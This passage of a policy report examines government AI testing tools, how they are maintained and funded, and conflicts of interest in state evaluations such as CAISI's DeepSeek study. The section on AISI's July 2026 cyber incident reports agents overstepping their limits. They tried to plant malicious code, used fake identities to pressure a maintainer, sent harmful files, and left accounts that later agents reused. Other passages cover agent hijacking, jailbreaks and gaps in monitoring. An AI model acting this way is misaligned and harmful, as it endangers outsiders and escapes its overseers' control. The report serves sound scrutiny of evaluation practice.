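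| Dioptra | NIST | Version 1.0.0, July 2024 |

Inspect is still being actively developed. Its version number rose by 16 between 26 September and 31 October 2026, or about one release every two days if AISI published every version. Allaire's move out of government hasn't stopped the work, but much of the coding appears to be his, so the project might slow down a lot if he stopped contributing.

The Singaporean tools are harder to judge. On its website, the foundation now advertises Moonshot as "integrated with Starter Kit" and AI Verify as faster than before, but it doesn't date these changes. A company could ask the foundation when it last ran each test on a current model.

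The dates for the American tools are more worrying. NIST may have done later work on either tool without announcing it prominently, but anyone who wants to use one should first try to reproduce a known result. The age of AgentDojo-Inspect matters less because most of its fixes are also in the original AgentDojo.

AISI's Engineering Playbook is too new to be outdated. AISI calls it a snapshot of current methods and promises to keep it up to date. That promise is weaker evidence of future maintenance than a record of regular releases, because AISI could reassign the staff who do the updates.

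### Choosing who should maintain a tool

| Arrangement | Example | What could stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Dioptra | The agency cuts the budget or reassigns the staff |
| Contractor | Inspect Evals in 2025 | The agency doesn't renew the contract |
| State-owned foundation | AI Verify and Moonshot | The parent agency changes its priorities |
| Independent non-profit | Petri | Funders leave, or the founder does |

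A contractor is probably the easiest of these for a government to cut, because the agency can let the contract expire without dismissing anyone. Arcadia's capacity fell from 1.5 to 1.2 staff while the number of tests was rising. In-house staff are harder to remove, but an agency may struggle to replace a specialist who leaves. Inspect mostly avoided this problem because Allaire kept working on it from outside.

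How quickly maintainers respond seems to depend more on staffing than on legal form. While Inspect was still inside AISI, its developers often answered Apollo Research's questions within hours. One contributor to Inspect Evals reported that the maintainers had reviewed five of six code changes within three working days. Both teams were quick when they had enough people, and Arcadia expected a backlog once it had fewer.

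The arrangements differ more in accountability. Ministers answer to Parliament for AISI's work, and AISI can hold a contractor to its contract. Other users of Inspect Evals, such as METR and CAISI, can complain to the contractor, but they don't pay it and so can't withhold payment. An independent non-profit answers to its board and, in practice, to its funders. A government that relies on the non-profit's software but doesn't fund it may have no say in what the non-profit does next.

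Donations protect a project from public budget cuts but carry a political risk. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some outside evaluators had come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The movement's supporters have funded a lot of AI safety work, including through Open Philanthropy. A government might stop using a donor-funded tool because of such ties, even if the code worked.

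Having several funders reduces the damage when one leaves, which is why Arcadia wanted to diversify. But each funder may wait for the others to pay. Nanda and Hobbhahn gave money while arguing that a larger funder should take over.

For the tests that governments rely on, the best arrangement is probably a mixture of in-house and contracted maintenance. AISI should keep at least two engineers who can approve and release changes to Inspect without Meridian's help. It could contract out the upkeep of individual tests but pay for several years at a time. Three years at the level Arcadia wanted in 2025 would cost about £1.1 million. The contract could require the contractor to rerun a sample from every test each quarter, always using at least one open-weight model whose files stay the same. If that model's score changed by more than chance would explain, the contractor would know that something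 in the test had changed.

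## Does a government's name make a tool more trustworthy?

A bank that downloads Inspect doesn't have to trust the British government much, because its engineers can read the scorer, rerun a test and compare the answers with the log. But they can't learn from the code why an agency tested one company's model and not another's, or which results it left out, so the bank has to trust the agency about those choices.

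An early British example shows how much those choices matter. Raconteur, a business publication, reported that AISI had tested 22 models and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours in 1.8 million attempts, or about one in 29. Every model had weaknesses, but AISI didn't name the models, so a company choosing between two of them couldn't tell which was safer, however good the code was. At the time AISI had published only two detailed evaluations of named models, though it has published more since.

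### The case for trusting a state tester

AISI and CAISI have no AI model to sell. A developer that tests its own model gains from a good score, and a private testing firm may hesitate to write a harsh report about a client it hopes to keep. A civil servant has neither problem. (GovTech is an exception, since it built both LionGuard and one of the benchmarks used to test it.)

Governments also know things that private testers don't. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state-backed evaluators have unique expertise in judging risks to national security. If a model gives advice on making a weapon, a private tester can compare the advice with published science, while a government may know from classified work whether the method is practical. But the government can't publish that knowledge, so the more a result depends on it, the less outsiders can check.

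Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that AISI could act as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. But they also want it to help build a British testing industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. These roles could conflict, for example if AISI found that a foreign testing firm was better than its British rivals.

### When the tester also promotes an industry

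IMDA's job includes developing Singapore's digital industry, and it also publishes tools that test that industry's products. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes the October kit as one of several recent tools meant to establish Singapore's global reputation as an AI safety testbed.

That aim could make the tests too lenient, because a series of bad results would embarrass local companies. It could also make them stricter, because foreign customers wouldn't respect a testbed that never found a fault. Published results would help show which is happening, but Singapore's testing schemes keep them confidential.

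#### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

The American conflict of interest is easier to examine. CAISI's job includes promoting US dominance of AI standards, and in September 2025 it published a 69-page comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The table gives the main results, as reported in BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* and Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

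| Subject | What CAISI found | Choice that could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | American models did better on nearly all of 19 benchmarks | Which benchmarks to include |
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times more likely than American models to follow planted instructions | Which attacks to use |
| Jailbreaks | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for American models | Which jailbreaks to use |
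| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often | Which narratives to test |
| Cost | One American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best, with similar performance | Which American model to compare |

The jailbreak gap is so large that a slightly different set of attacks probably wouldn't close it. The political result depends more on CAISI's choices. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI wrote its own test for Chinese censorship because no standard one existed. That test is useful to someone who wants a chatbot to summarise news about China, but because it is built around Beijing's narratives, it can't show whether American models repeat false claims from Washington.

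The cost result applies to one American model, although Tom's Hardware describes American models in general as about 35% cheaper. The announcement includes adoption, which has little to do with safety. This suggests that NIST was also interested in commercial competition.

Politicians then expressed much more confidence in the results than the researchers had. MeriTalk quotes the Commerce Department as saying that the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI itself called the results preliminary, acknowledged limitations in its methods and said it was not claiming that any model was better in general.

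In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who also makes AI models, accuses NIST of creating a security scare and objects that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft by DeepSeek's models. This is a good answer to anyone who cites the report as proof that DeepSeek spies on users, but it doesn't answer the hijacking result. An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email can leak a user's files without anyone at DeepSeek intending it.

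#### Later checks on CAISI's results

Later British tests provide a partial check on CAISI's view of DeepSeek. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is closer to CAISI's estimate of eight months than to the two months implied by DeepSeek's own results. But the finding covers only one of the five subjects CAISI tested, and it doesn't check the 2025 findings on hijacking, jailbreaks and political content. The two institutes also aren't fully independent of each other, since they have jointly evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

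CAISI has also published results that were awkward for American companies. NIST reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model in CAISI's comparison. DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. An office that cared only about promoting American products would have had little reason to publish this.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is harder to judge. The company placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a benchmark CAISI had built. GLM-5.2 may have done better on public tests because it was trained on similar questions. CAISI's benchmark may also happen to suit American models. CAISI could help settle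 this by letting a laboratory in another country rerun the test confidentially.

Trust also depends on which models an agency chooses to write about. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and AISI published joint evaluations of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since September 2025 CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, Kimi K3. A buyer needs equally detailed warnings about American models, and comparisons with a weaker Chinese rival don't provide them.

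CAISI may also be losing some of its political independence. In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office had reportedly made the request that interrupted AISI's access to new models. Foreign buyers would have less reason to trust tests run by staff who report to the White House, even if those tests were just as accurate.

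### Working with the companies whose products they test

According to Chee, IMDA developed its kit for testing agents in consultation with government agencies and more than 20 companies that deploy or test AI, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. IMDA had announced an AI safety partnership with Microsoft four months earlier. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reports that both consider the partnership crucial because AI is moving faster than any single organisation can manage.

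IMDA probably needs this help, because companies that run agents know how the agents fail and what their logs record. If IMDA asked testers to examine a kind of decision that common agent software doesn't log, testers using that software couldn't follow that part of the guide.

But a company can also influence a test through small changes in wording. Suppose a draft asks whether an agent ever exceeds its permissions, and a vendor suggests adding "in normal use". The addition could exclude an agent that an attacker has hijacked, even though it sounds reasonable. IMDA could make such influence visible by publishing the companies' comments and the changes it made in response.

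Who else takes part also matters. Chee names only companies and public bodies, though the list may be incomplete. A consumer group might have asked about the person who lost their place on the gym's waiting list and never agreed to deal with an AI agent.

AISI also has close relationships with companies, including partnerships with Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which can give it access that ordinary customers lack. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that, as a trusted testing partner, AISI can switch off developers' filters against cyber misuse. This lets it measure what a model can do, as well as how often the filters stop it.

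AISI depends on developers' goodwill for this access, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. It still publishes unflattering results. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.) This is reassuring, but outsiders can't know whether a company has ever persuaded AISI to leave something out.

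CAISI's summary of the Gray Swan hijacking competition is less useful to buyers because it doesn't name the models that resisted attacks best or worst. CAISI worked on the analysis with several leading AI developers. It also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was unclear which standards those tests would use. Publishing the standards before testing would make it harder for a company to negotiate easier ones.

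### Companies that test themselves

A company can run AI Verify on its own product and announce that it used the Singapore government's toolkit. The announcement would be true even if the company had answered "No" to 29 of 85 checks, as the fictional lender in AI Verify's sample report did.

A company can also repeat a test until it gets a good result. Suppose a chatbot leaks private data in response to 5% of prompts, and the company counts a run of 50 prompts without a leak as a pass. These numbers are invented. The chance of passing one run is:

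0.95^50 ≈ 8%

If the company does ten independent runs, the chance of passing at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.077)^10 ≈ 55%

A company with a leaky chatbot would therefore have a better than even chance of getting one clean report to advertise. Accredited outside testers make this harder, but a company may still be able to choose which of the testers' reports to publish.

Singapore's main protection is its warning that AI Verify has no pass mark and doesn't guarantee safety. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers AI Verify and Moonshot, adds a little more because it doesn't give users permission to use the publisher's trade marks, except as needed to describe where the software came from. Downloading the code therefore doesn't entitle a company to put the AI Verify logo on its product as a seal of approval. The MIT licence that covers Inspect doesn't mention trade marks.

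Consumer law in Britain and Singapore also prohibits false claims of official approval. But a company could truthfully say its product was "tested with the government's AI Verify toolkit", and some customers would probably still think the government had approved the product.

An experiment could measure how much the government's name affects them. Researchers would show people the same chatbot with one of four randomly chosen labels:

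- no label
- "tested with a private company's toolkit"
- "tested with the government's toolkit"
- "tested with the government's toolkit: 29 of 85 checks not met"

They would then ask each person how safe they thought the chatbot was. Comparing the second and third labels would show the effect of the government's name. If the third label raised trust and the fourth lowered it, IMDA would have a strong reason to require companies that use the AI Verify logo to publish the full report.

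### AISI's cyber incident

A tester with no conflict of interest can still make serious mistakes. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. AISI had been running a hacking exercise in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. It had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Some agents had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise.

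In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also tried to send harmful files to real people. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others, and later agents found and used the accounts it left.

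AISI reviewed all 122 runs of the exercise. Its figures fit those in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3%. These figures aren't reliable estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere, because AISI tested them under unusual conditions and the runs weren't independent. Some agents used what earlier agents had left behind.

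AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert. It also accepts that its own decisions contributed to the agents' behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI also hadn't explicitly told the agents not to use the internet against real people. Some agents did this even with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour.

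The monitoring was also inadequate. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from AISI's general security system, which detected the unusual traffic. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the agents' actions.

AISI had deliberately opened the internet connection, and no agent broke out of its sandbox. However, AISI advises testers in its published guidance to match the sandbox to the design of the test, and it says it used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. The incident is therefore a reason to doubt how AISI ran this test, but only weak evidence against its published software. Someone who uses that software with the same permissive settings could have the same problem.

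#### The pause and the October changes

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it could resume most of its evaluation work. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber agency, had supported the improvements.

AISI now has tighter controls on internet access, and staff must justify that access for each test. It monitors evaluations while they run, to flag or block actions outside the task. It has also changed how it designs tests, so that containment doesn't depend on the model behaving well. In its August report, AISI had also promised more checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

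Some risk remains, because a monitor may fail to recognise a new kind of attack and staff under pressure may approve internet access too easily. If AISI restricts agents too much, it may underestimate what a real attacker could do with them. AISI described the October changes as a first phase and resumed most, but not all, of its evaluations.

The models are also improving quickly. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. AISI is evidently running demanding cyber tests again, and it needs to contain agents that are better at hacking than those it tested in July.

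### Does admitting a mistake make a tester more credible?

AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after discovering the incident. AI companies had recently disclosed similar incidents, so the software developer Willison (2026) responded with "It happened again". This time a government institute had accidentally attacked outsiders while testing models with their safety filters off. Prompt disclosure doesn't excuse the failure for the maintainer who dealt with the fake identities.

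But counting disclosed incidents is a poor way to compare testers, because an institute that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. AISI also promised to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which could reveal more incidents.

AISI would have struggled to keep this incident secret, because the agent had left traces on a public website and at least two outsiders had noticed the malicious code. The disclosure is more impressive for revealing what outsiders couldn't have discovered, such as the faulty prompts and the missing monitoring. AISI also admitted it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

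AISI and Anthropic published separate follow-up investigations on 23 October. AISI had an interest in blaming the model, and Anthropic in blaming the test. AISI (2026) concluded that failures in the model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as intended and respects its limits, had contributed, but accepted that test environments must prevent harm even when a model misbehaves. Anthropic emphasised that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the safeguards, but agreed that its model had gone beyond the intended scope of the test. It is reassuring that they agreed on the basic facts, because each had a reason to dispute an unfair account by the other.

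The companies also had reasons to stay on good terms with AISI. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* quotes OpenAI as saying the test conditions "do not reflect ordinary use" and that it would continue working with evaluators. That suggests the disclosure did not immediately damage the relationship, but a company that wants to keep working with AISI isn't the best judge of whether AISI's tests are now safe.

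AISI said in August that it intended to have METR review the incident independently. METR uses Inspect for much of its own work, so it has some interest in AISI's success, but it has less reason than AISI or Anthropic to protect their reputations. The most useful review would test the new controls as well as explain the failure. For example, METR could plant harmless unauthorised actions in a trial run and measure how many the monitors catch and how quickly.
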